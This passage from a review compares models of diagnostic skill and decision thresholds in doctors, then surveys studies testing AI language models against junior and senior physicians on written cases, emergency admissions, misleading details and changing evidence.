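In an invented example, a reader with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 would call 347 of the same 1,000 patients ill and still miss 31 of the 100 with the disease. A reader with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1.25 would call only 172 ill and miss 23. Telling the first reader to make fewer diagnoses would reduce false alarms but increase misses, whereas better training could reduce both.

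Breast screening can show the opposite pattern. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which covered 106,093 screens, radiologists who referred more women for further tests also detected a larger share of the cancers (correlation 0.75), as would happen if they differed in threshold. Experience was almost unrelated to how often radiologists referred women or found cancer, but the published p-value implies that there were only about eight radiologists, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

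The rectal cancer study *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature* shows how a threshold can hide a senior doctor's skill. One junior, one mid-level and one senior radiologist judged from scans whether each of 604 lymph nodes was malignant. The bottom row is calculated from the published counts.

| | Junior | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodes detected | 37% | 55% | 39% |
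| False alarms among benign nodes | 16% | 29% | 5% |
| All nodes classified correctly | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Skill (d′) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.37 |

The mid-level radiologist found the most malignant nodes, and the senior one found hardly more than the junior. By d′, however, the junior and mid-level radiologists are about equally skilled and differ mainly in threshold, while the senior radiologist is far more skilled but requires much more evidence before calling a node malignant. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, the senior radiologist would have detected about 79% of the malignant nodes using the mid-level radiologist's threshold. The study had only one radiologist at each level, so it is useful as an example but not as evidence about seniority.

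A difference in only the detection rate or only the false alarm rate could therefore reflect either skill or threshold. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years in their post detected 72% of cases and trainees 53%, with no significant difference in false alarms. This probably reflects skill, but the pilot was small, so the radiologists could also have had a somewhat lower threshold.

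Thresholds matter for written cases too. The domain model has no term for how readily a doctor gives a particular diagnosis, so if every patient in a test has the same disease, the model will overestimate the skill of doctors who give that diagnosis readily.

### Bayesian, script and similarity models

The models above predict how often a doctor will be right, but not how the doctor gets from findings to a diagnosis. Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how they should do this. The doctor takes the odds of a disease before hearing a finding and multiplies them by the finding's likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is in people with the disease divided by how common it is in people without it.

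Eva describes a 43-year-old woman who woke with sudden breathlessness. She has had a sore throat, fever and chills, and has been coughing up blood. She might have pneumonia or a blood clot in the lungs. Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia is four times as common as a clot in patients like her. The sore throat and fever are twice as likely with pneumonia, which raises the odds of pneumonia to 8 to 1. The blood and sudden onset are five times as likely with a clot, which lowers the odds to 8 to 5, or a 62% chance of pneumonia and a 38% chance of a clot. The findings taken together favour a clot, but pneumonia remains more likely because it is more common. The doctor should still test for a clot, because it could kill her and a 38% chance is well above any reasonable threshold for testing.

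Script-based models compare the patient with a stored outline of each disease, while similarity-based models compare the patient with remembered patients. In a simple similarity-based model, the probability of a disease is the total similarity of the remembered patients who had it, divided by the total similarity of all remembered patients. Suppose a doctor remembers 200 patients with migraine, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the new patient, and one with a brain abscess, with a similarity of 0.9. The probability of an abscess is 0.9 out of 20.9, or about 4%. If the doctor saw the patient with the abscess yesterday, and that memory counts ten times as much, the probability rises to 31%. Common diseases usually get higher probabilities in this model without the doctor calculating anything, because the doctor remembers more patients who had them.

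The three models make different predictions:

| | Bayesian updating | Illness scripts | Remembered patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | Needs strong evidence, but the doctor need never have seen it | Recognisable from a script learned in books, if the patient is typical | Hard to recognise without a remembered patient |
| Order of evidence | No effect | Early findings select a script and shape what the doctor looks for | No effect unless early findings bring a particular patient to mind |
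| Detail with no diagnostic value | No effect | No effect unless the script includes it | Misleads if it matches a patient with another disease |

Real doctors don't update their opinions as the Bayesian column shows. Elstein and Schwarz report that the order of findings affects final opinions, with later findings getting more weight. That conflicts with most accounts of premature closure, in which early findings count for too much. In Al Essa and colleagues' experiment, the position of the distracting finding made no clear difference to accuracy, so the result doesn't resolve this conflict. Any reliable effect of order contradicts Bayesian updating, but the script model specifically predicts that early findings will dominate.

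Details with no diagnostic value provide the clearest test of these models. In an experiment by Hatala and colleagues, which Norman describes, residents read the ECG of a 55-year-old banker with a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Some had earlier seen a heart attack in another 55-year-old banker, and others had seen one in an 80-year-old woman. Accuracy was 23% for those who had seen the other banker and 46% for those who had seen the woman. A patient's job has a likelihood ratio of about 1 here, so it should not change a Bayesian's opinion, and a script for either condition would hardly include banking. Only the similarity model predicts the error, although the researchers' choice of ambiguous ECGs probably made it larger.

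Rare diseases are harder to explain with the similarity model. Norman points out that doctors can't rely only on remembered patients, because they may have seen a rare condition long ago or never. Doctors can also overestimate how likely rare diseases are. Elstein and Schwarz say this happens because unusual patients are more memorable, which a similarity model can represent by giving those patients extra weight. Doctors who judge only how well a patient fits the typical picture of a disease will also overestimate rare diseases, because they ignore how common each disease is.

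Researchers can only test whether doctors update their estimates as the Bayesian model predicts if they separately measure the numbers doctors start from, because wrong starting numbers could otherwise explain almost any mistake. When researchers have measured them, they have found errors in the updating itself. Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors generally change their estimates too little as findings arrive. Doctors also tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one, which confuses how likely a disease is with how much evidence should be enough to act on.

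Another error is to treat related evidence as independent. Heart failure can cause both breathlessness when lying flat and swollen neck veins, partly through the same build-up of fluid. If each has a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying them to get 25 counts some of the evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists treated an AI system's prediction as independent of their own information. They also gave the prediction too little weight.

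Bayesian updating can still be useful for teaching, but probabilities are hard to remember. Norman describes an experiment by Elieson and Papa in which students who learned the probabilities of symptoms scored about 70%, compared with 58% for those who learned words like "usually". Woods later used the same materials and found that students who learned the mechanisms of the diseases did as well as the probability group at first and about 10% better a week later.

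A combination of models probably describes doctors best, in line with the two-step account by Brush and colleagues. Doctors can form their first hypotheses by similarity, then test them with a script or a rough version of Bayesian updating. Eva reports an experiment in which psychology students learned to read ECGs. Those told to both trust their sense of similarity and check specific features were more accurate than those told to do only one. This shows that combining the two processes can improve accuracy, although beginners may not reason like experienced doctors.

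### What a usable model must separate

Each quantity in these models requires a different kind of test data:

| Quantity | What researchers need in order to estimate it |
|---|---|
| General skill | Many cases from several domains |
| Skill in a domain | Many cases from that domain |
| Difficulty of a case | The same case given to many doctors |
| Variation from case to case | Several cases of similar difficulty in the same domain |
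| Decision threshold | Patients without the disease as well as patients with it |
| Beliefs about how common diseases are | Probability estimates before the doctor hears the findings |
| Weight given to each finding | Probability estimates before and after the finding |

Calibration needs its own measurement as well, because a doctor's stated confidence can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

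Seniority isn't in the table because it works better as a possible cause of these quantities than as a substitute for them. Researchers could let general skill depend on years in practice, and skill in a domain depend on how many relevant patients a doctor has seen, with the benefit of seeing more patients levelling off as it did for the Japanese trainees. They could also let the decision threshold depend on seniority, separately from skill. This would show whether a consultant who finds more disease than a registrar is better at recognising it or just willing to diagnose it on weaker evidence.

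## How AI systems have scored against junior and senior doctors

In two recent tests, AI systems gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about 80% of cases. This was four times the doctors' average in one test, but only three percentage points more than the better of two doctors in the other. Much of the difference between the two results is explained by the choice of cases, which doctors the AI was compared with, and the conditions those doctors worked under.

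The AI systems in these tests are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or systems built on them.

### Older models against residents and specialists

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. On average, the AI systems were right 52.1% of the time. Seventeen of the studies also tested doctors, on between 11 and 500 cases. Takita and colleagues classed trainees and residents as "non-experts" and all doctors beyond that stage as "experts". An expert could therefore have finished training one year or 30 years earlier, and did not have to demonstrate skill at diagnosis.

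| Doctors compared with AI | Doctors' lead in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The experts did significantly better than AI (p = 0.007), but the non-experts did not (p = 0.93). The second result doesn't show that AI and residents were equally good, because the interval for non-experts is compatible with AI being anywhere from 14 points better to 16 points worse.

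The gap between experts and non-experts is also less certain than it looks. Only three of the 17 studies, all in radiology, tested both groups. Eight tested only experts and six only non-experts. The analysis adjusted for specialty but not for how hard the cases were, so part of the experts' advantage could come from differences in case difficulty between studies.

Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the 83 studies at high risk of bias. Many studies used few cases, and AI companies had not disclosed their training data, which might have included some of the test cases. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies did not report their instructions to the AI in a standard way, so nobody can tell how much the AI would have improved with better instructions.

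These results are out of date. Of the 83 studies, 54 tested GPT-4 and 40 tested GPT-3.5, both of which OpenAI replaced long ago. Some of the newer models in the analysis, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly worse than experts, although only a few studies tested each of them.

### Residents and attendings on the same written cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested two later OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1. One of their experiments, which reports residents and attendings separately, used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each case had four stages, and two attending physicians scored the written reasoning at each stage on a ten-point scale. The o1-preview model got full marks for 78 of 80 answers (98%), the older GPT-4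 for 47 of 80 (59%), attendings for 28 of 80 (35%) and residents for 16 of 72 (22%).

The attendings scored 13 points higher than the residents, but with this many answers, that difference could be due to chance. The gap between o1-preview and both groups of doctors is far too big to be. However, the scale measures how well people document their reasoning, not how well they diagnose. An attending who condenses a case into a few phrases, as the internists did in Schmidt and Boshuizen's recall experiments, could lose marks for not writing down all their reasoning.

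Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many dangerous "cannot-miss" diseases each group listed at the first stage. On this measure, which is closer to diagnosis, o1-preview was not significantly better than attendings or residents. But each group had only 16 to 18 answers, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Another experiment tested o1-preview on six written cases that researchers have never released publicly, so the AI could not have seen them in training. It compared the AI with 25 generalist doctors, who could use ordinary references such as internet searches. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for the doctors. After allowing for differences between cases and doctors, the AI's lead was about 20 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. This suggests that o1-preview does better than the doctors on such cases, but six cases are too few to be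 sure.

The paper's comparison with "hundreds of physicians" depends mainly on a third experiment, in which 290 residents, 202 attendings and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The emergency experiment, which attracted the strongest claims, included two doctors. In the third experiment, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. On a case of possible heart disease, o1-preview was clearly better than the clinicians at judging the probability after a test.

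An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The model's lead on the six unreleased cases was not statistically significant in either version, and the published version's title no longer includes the word "superhuman".

### Second opinions on emergency patients

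For the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients admitted through the emergency room of a Boston teaching hospital over two weeks. The published analysis covers 76 of them. The o1 model and two attending internists read the same text from each patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

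Two other attendings read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to decide the reference diagnosis. They then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without being told who had written them. The researchers disguised the source by reducing every answer to a plain ranked list and using a language model to spell out abbreviations. A list counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

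| Patients diagnosed correctly (of 76) | o1 | First attending | Second attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The two scorers usually could not identify the source of a list, answering "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists. The first scorer identified the source correctly for 15%. If that is a share of all the lists, as it seems to be, this scorer guessed on 16% of them and was almost always right. The scoring was therefore not completely blind, though too few lists were recognised to explain much of o1's lead.

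Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that o1's lead over the attendings was widest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. Measured against the average of the two attendings, though, the lead was about the same at triage (11 patients) and after the emergency doctor's assessment (11 or 12), then halved by admission (5 or 6). Part of this narrowing is expected, because the cases had become easier and left less room for a difference. On the log-odds scale of the earlier model of diagnostic skill, o1's lead fell only from about 0.6 to 0.4.

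The records probably also helped narrow the gap. By the second stage they included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and by the third the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. Residents had written many of these notes, and attendings had added their own. Anyone reading the file at admission could see what the doctors who had examined the patient thought was wrong. The 82%, like the attendings' 79% and 70%, therefore partly reflects skill at using other doctors' work.

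This is much better evidence than most earlier tests provide, because the patients were real and nobody had chosen or tidied up their cases for teaching. But the experiment compared o1 with only two doctors. At admission, one of them diagnosed seven more patients correctly than the other, and o1 diagnosed two more than the better doctor. Both were internists, not emergency physicians, and could not see or talk to the patients. Because every patient had been admitted, the experiment didn't test whether o1 would raise false alarms about people who could safely go home.

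OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. Brodeur and colleagues point out that newer models such as o3 had replaced it by the time their paper appeared. o3 is now also out of date.

### Generalists on cases chosen for difficulty

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes a single language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 case conferences from the NEJM, which selects such cases because they are difficult and instructive.

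Earlier tests usually presented the whole case at once. Here the doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. A language model with access to the case file answered the questions and made up plausible results for any test not in the file. Another language model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if the differences would hardly change the patient's treatment.

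The comparison group was 21 generalist doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions into a chat window and were not allowed to look anything up, because the published answers are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right on average, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3, got between 80% and 85.5% right, depending on its budget for tests.

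Most of that lead came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel mainly cut costs. On its own, o3 ordered tests and visits worth about $7,850 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO reached 80% for about $2,400, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 focused on antibiotic side effects, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests.

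Microsoft published a newer version of this work in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, whereas the preprint had said four times. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박 [Park], 2026), gives more detailed figures that explain the difference.

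| Version and cases | What doctors could use | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, NEJM cases | No references | 20% | 80% to 85.5% |
| 2026, NEJM cases | No references | 22% | 83% |
| 2026, NEJM cases | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| 2026, emergency admissions | Not given in the news report | 47% | 80% |

The scores of the system and of doctors without references barely changed between the versions. The ratio fell because the newer version also reports scores for doctors who could look things up, as they would at work. Allowing references reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 percentage points to 47, or by about a quarter. Some of those doctors might have found the published case online, so 36% may overstate how much references help. Either way, the ban on references explains only a small part of the gap.

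The choice of cases made a bigger difference. On records of emergency admissions, the doctors got 47% right, while MAI-DxO did about as well as on the NEJM cases. It led by 33 points, compared with 61 points over doctors without references on the NEJM cases. The smaller lead is consistent with the NEJM cases being especially hard for doctors. A journal has no reason to publish a case that any generalist would solve, so a test built from its cases uses ones that generalists do badly on. The emergency result, in which MAI-DxO was still far ahead, is a better guide to ordinary hospital work.

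None of this shows how MAI-DxO compares with the doctors who would normally diagnose such patients. Nori and colleagues give the example of a hard-to-identify cancer, where a primary care doctor would form initial hypotheses and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would order the specialised tests. Park reports a similar objection from the technology site TechCrunch, that in real hospitals specialists or teams handle cases this difficult.

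The log-odds model gives a rough idea of how good a specialist would have to be. If a generalist has a 20% chance of solving a case, a specialist with an advantage of 1.5 in that field, like the invented cardiologist in the earlier example, would have a 53% chance. To reach 83%, the specialist would need an advantage of about 3, or about 2.2 if a generalist with references has a 36% chance. Some specialists may be that good on typical diseases in their field, but Nori and colleagues did not test any. A comparison with specialists would also have to account for how the right one is chosen, because sending a patient to an oncologist already gives away part of the answer.

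The generalists' 20% on the NEJM cases isn't comparable with the 50% to 55% that the two attendings scored at triage in Boston, because the attendings could list five diseases and the generalists had to commit to one. AI results also depend on whether the test requires one diagnosis or a list. According to HealthDay (2026), Rao and colleagues found that language models gave accurate final diagnoses but were worse at producing a differential. The study tested 21 models, according to Mass General Brigham, whose researchers led it. A poor score for differentials shows that AI is behind doctors only if doctors do better at the same task.

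All the NEJM patients were ill, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital in the Boston experiment, on a study with real patients.

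### The experts who present the published cases

At each NEJM case conference, an expert doctor works through a case in front of colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital and argues for a diagnosis. This doctor is much harder for an AI to match than a generalist with 12 minutes and no books. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, an AI system built to do the same job. It reads the opening description of a case, looks up two similar cases, searches 1.6 million medical abstracts, and writes a discussion with references.

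Five internists read pairs of discussions of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly in 16 of 62 attempts (26%). On the 22 cases where they also rated quality, they gave CaBot higher average marks for its diagnoses, justifications and references, and for how engaging it was.

The internists were right 26% of the time, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the internists could not tell CaBot's text from the expert's, but they apparently noticed a difference and misinterpreted it. One of them thought that the expert's text had "AI speech patterns". The ratings are good evidence that CaBot writes a more convincing discussion than a selected expert, but not that its discussion is more accurate. The experts had also written for a live audience and a journal,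 not for these four ratings.

The same paper introduces CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions in ten kinds of task, drawn mainly from 7,102 case conferences. CaBot, using o3, answered 81% of the text questions correctly, compared with 76% for both o3 alone and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CaBot did worse on questions with images (68%). Several tasks lack results from a large group of doctors, so these scores are more useful for ranking AI systems than for comparing them with doctors. AI accuracy also depends on how much information the system gets. In 377 cases divided into steps, o3 had the right disease somewhere on its list 27% of the time after the first step, and its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

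Buckley and colleagues also gave a newer version of CaBot, based on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients referred to the programme because their doctors had been unable to diagnose them. These patients are an extreme example of selection by difficulty. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%), but some of the letters mentioned the eventual diagnosis as a possibility. In 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%). In most of the 72 cases, the reference diagnosis was only the programme's leading suggestion, so CaBot may have agreed with an opinion that later proves wrong.

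### Ward diagnoses and senior panels in Johannesburg

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten AI models' diagnoses with those doctors made on the wards of a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. Registrars and consultants both write notes there, and the study scores them together, so it can't show how either group did alone. Panels of two senior specialists reviewed 300 patients' records and agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. Three language models then scored the ward's diagnoses and the ten AI models' diagnoses against the panels', on scales from 1 to 5.

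All ten AI models scored higher than the ward's doctors. The best, GPT-5.1, averaged 3.35 on a combined score for diagnosis, differential diagnosis and patient safety, compared with 2.50 for the doctors. The doctors had worked under time pressure and with incomplete information, while the models received a complete record that researchers had assembled afterwards. The doctors' scores are a realistic baseline for that hospital, but they don't measure how well the same doctors could diagnose in better conditions.

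Three features of the study make the gap look larger. Doctors wrote the ward notes to care for patients, not to be tested, so the notes often lacked a proper differential. The differential accounts for about a quarter of the gap in the combined score. The researchers also selected 161 of the 300 patients because the AI models disagreed with the ward about them. On the other 139, whom they chose largely at random, the ward scored 2.63, and the models still did better. Finally, the language models that did the scoring were stricter than human specialists. After Bassett and colleagues adjusted the scores to match the specialists' marking, GPT-5.1's lead fell from 0.85 to 0.44.

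Anthropic's two models accepted no more than 100 images per patient, so they gave a diagnosis for only about 65% of the cases. Their average scores exclude the other cases, which a doctor in practice would also have to diagnose. The researchers at first mistakenly supplied the radiology reports as images too blurred to read. When they supplied readable ones, the models' scores rose by about 6% on average. The test dates from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

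Bassett and colleagues then asked their two most senior panels to look again at 20 cases in which the AI models and the first panels disagreed most. Measured against the senior panels' diagnoses, GPT-5.1 scored 3.29, the first panels 2.57 and the ward 2.25. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels, although for some the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result suggests that some of the AI models' apparent errors in the main test were errors by the specialists who set the reference diagnosis. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 is generally better than a pair of senior specialists. The researchers picked the 20 cases for disagreement, so the cases were likely to include the first panels' worst mistakes. The senior panels could also see the AI models' diagnoses before giving their own and may have been persuaded by them.

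## How AI systems handle misleading and changing evidence

Two AI systems can both get 80% of cases right and still differ in how they respond to a misleading detail or to a new finding that contradicts their first answer. Experiments by Krupat and colleagues and by Mamede and colleagues suggest that such situations help to separate stronger from weaker human diagnosticians.

### Judging one new finding at a time

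The script concordance test measures how people revise a diagnosis. Each item gives a description of a patient, a hypothesis and one new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same items. The score for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

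Suppose a 60-year-old man has had chest pain for an hour, and the hypothesis is a heart attack. The new finding is that pressing on his chest makes the pain worse. Ten experts answer as follows (invented figures):

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who answered like a randomly chosen member of this panel would average 73%, so a score of 73% on such items doesn't mean being wrong 27% of the time.

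McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 of these items to ten language models and compared the models' scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attendings. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the ten sets of items, but did not perform as well as senior residents or attendings.

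The models chose the extreme answers too often. They also had trouble with irrelevant findings, which made up about 30% of the items. McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that the models treated these findings as meaningful about 90% of the time. That could lower a model's score by up to 27 points, which is most of the gap between o3 and full marks.

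Panel scoring rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong. If a large study showed that tenderness was equally common in people with and without heart attacks, the correct answer to the item above would be 0, which scores only 0.33. The choice of panel can also affect the score. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a test in which six language models replaced the expert panel. An AI system might do well on such a test just by resembling those models.

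This objection weakens the finding about extreme answers, because doctors tend to change their estimates too little. If a disease has a probability of 20% and a finding is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the finding should raise the probability to 71%. If the panel cautiously answers +1, a model that answers +2 loses marks for what may be the better judgement. The objection explains less about irrelevant findings, where the models gave weight to details that most experts dismissed. But if the panel's own answers determined which findings counted as irrelevant, experts were bound to do well on them.

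PcMED Project suggests that training AI models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, seemed to support this, because the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o in the published version. All these models are now out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

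### When a familiar pattern gives the wrong answer

Someone who has solved many similar problems may reach for the usual solution even when it no longer works. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Kim and colleagues (2025) designed mARC-QA, a set of medical questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported that language models relied on common patterns and overlooked evidence about the particular patient.

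Chen and colleagues built a larger test from 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is typical of one disease. The second keeps most of the story but replaces the findings that distinguish that disease from a competing one, so the competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. They counted how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the second. If a model gets 80 first cases right and repeats the diagnosis for 40 of the corresponding second cases, its error rate on this measure is 50%.

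Accuracy on altered cases is a better test of flexibility when it excludes cases where the model couldn't diagnose even the typical version. Chen and colleagues tested 17 AI systems and report that the leading models did well on typical cases but often repeated the original diagnosis on the altered ones. They attribute about 35% of the errors by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to missing the key evidence, 43% to analysing it too little and 22% to explaining it away.

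GPT-5 was also one of three AI models that checked whether the altered cases pointed to the new disease, and each pair needed approval from two of them. So GPT-5 may have approved some diagnoses that it failed to make itself when tested.

Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the AI systems with doctors diagnosing the same cases, so the test can't show whether AI is less flexible than a resident or a consultant.

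### Adding one misleading detail

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar tested AI models and clinicians on the same misleading details. They wrote two versions of each of 100 short multiple-choice cases, one with an extra detail that suggested a less likely disease. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The intended answer to both is an upper respiratory infection, and the misleading alternative is malaria.

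The researchers gave all 100 cases to 22 AI models in June 2026. Forty-seven people, including eight medical students, answered questions from 21 of the cases. The table shows results for those 21 cases.

| | Correct without the detail | Correct with the detail | Chose the misleading diagnosis with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (8) | 71% | 29% | 42% |
| Residents and fellows (17) | 92% | 67% | 16% |
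| Attendings and consultants (20) | 90% | 58% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 39% | 59% |
| All AI models | 91% | 12% | 85% |

The three strongest models beat every group of people when the detail was left out, but did worse than both residents and attendings when it was included. A test that used only the version without the detail would therefore have ranked these models above both groups of doctors.

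Attendings chose the misleading diagnosis more often than residents, but this is weak evidence that experience makes doctors easier to mislead. The groups are small, and participants in the United States chose it about three times as often as those in Israel (41% against 13%). If the residents and attendings came from different countries, that could explain the gap.

Norman's objection to the experiment with the lawyer's old prostate cancer also applies to this answer key. A trip to Nigeria makes malaria more likely, and a doctor should test for it even if a common virus remains the best guess. Nadkarni and Omar defend their key on the grounds that participants chose the intended diagnosis 86% of the time without the detail. But this doesn't validate the key for the version with the detail, where only 55% of participants' answers matched it.

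The 21 cases also make the AI models look unusually easy to mislead. On these cases, the detail raised the three strongest models' share of misleading diagnoses from almost zero to 59%. On all 100 cases, the share rose from 23% to 51%, which implies an increase of only about 20 points on the 79 cases that people didn't see.

A different instruction removed much of the effect. When Nadkarni and Omar told the models to prioritise common causes and not to let vivid details decide the answer unless they materially changed the probability, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the misleading diagnosis in 20% of all cases with the detail, down from 51%. Its accuracy under this instruction was 75% with or without the detail. When they instead told it to avoid missing rare or serious diseases, it chose the misleading diagnosis in 67% of cases with the detail. The model's decision threshold evidently depends heavily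 on its instructions, so some of its errors may come from caution about dangerous diseases. However, the helpful instruction listed travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as examples of vivid details, which partly revealed how the cases were designed to mislead.

The researchers switched off reasoning modes to treat all 22 models alike, but the models might resist misleading details better with reasoning on. The human participants typically took only 7 to 14 seconds over each answer, so the results don't show how well they would do with careful thought.

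People were less confident when they chose the misleading diagnosis (3.4 out of 5) than when they answered the same version correctly (3.9). In a sample of the AI models' answers, the share that were both wrong and highly confident rose from 17% without the misleading detail to 40% with it. Much of that rise came from the models making more mistakes. People and AI models rated their confidence on different scales, so these figures can't show which were better calibrated.

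### Revising an estimate as a patient changes

An AI system that follows a patient over several hours may have its own earlier judgment included in its input. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied how this affects its later judgments. They gave language models data on 2,000 intensive-care patients at up to four points in the first day, and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours.

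In one experiment, researchers kept a patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate shown to the model. Raising that earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. When the model saw its own real earlier estimate, its error grew in 46% of later assessments and shrank in 30%.

This looks like anchoring, but the model, Qwen3-8B, could barely do the task. Given one record from shortly before ventilation and one from a patient who did not need it, it would rate the first as higher risk only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is reasonable to rely on an earlier estimate when you can't interpret the data. Zeng and Zhang found that earlier estimates also increased the average error of seven other models, but all were small by current standards. A stronger model might rely more on the data.

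The model also responded more strongly to bad news than to good news. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this gap arose because the estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for that. A system like this could be slow to detect that a patient is recovering.

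Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong reduced the estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. Zuo et al. (2026) likewise found that changing the instructions gave models limited protection against biased input. Nadkarni and Omar's instruction may have worked better because it specified the kinds of detail to distrust. Doctors also seem to gain more from specific knowledge than from general warnings.

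In the study by Rao and colleagues, the models also received information in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models worked through 29 cases and medical students scored their answers at each stage against a medical manual. According to HealthDay, the models failed on more than 80% of differential diagnoses but fewer than 40% of final diagnoses, so they often reached the right answer without listing the right alternatives. This doesn't necessarily show premature closure, because a whole list is harder to match to a manual than a single disease, and a model can consider a disease without listing it.

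### What written reasoning can show

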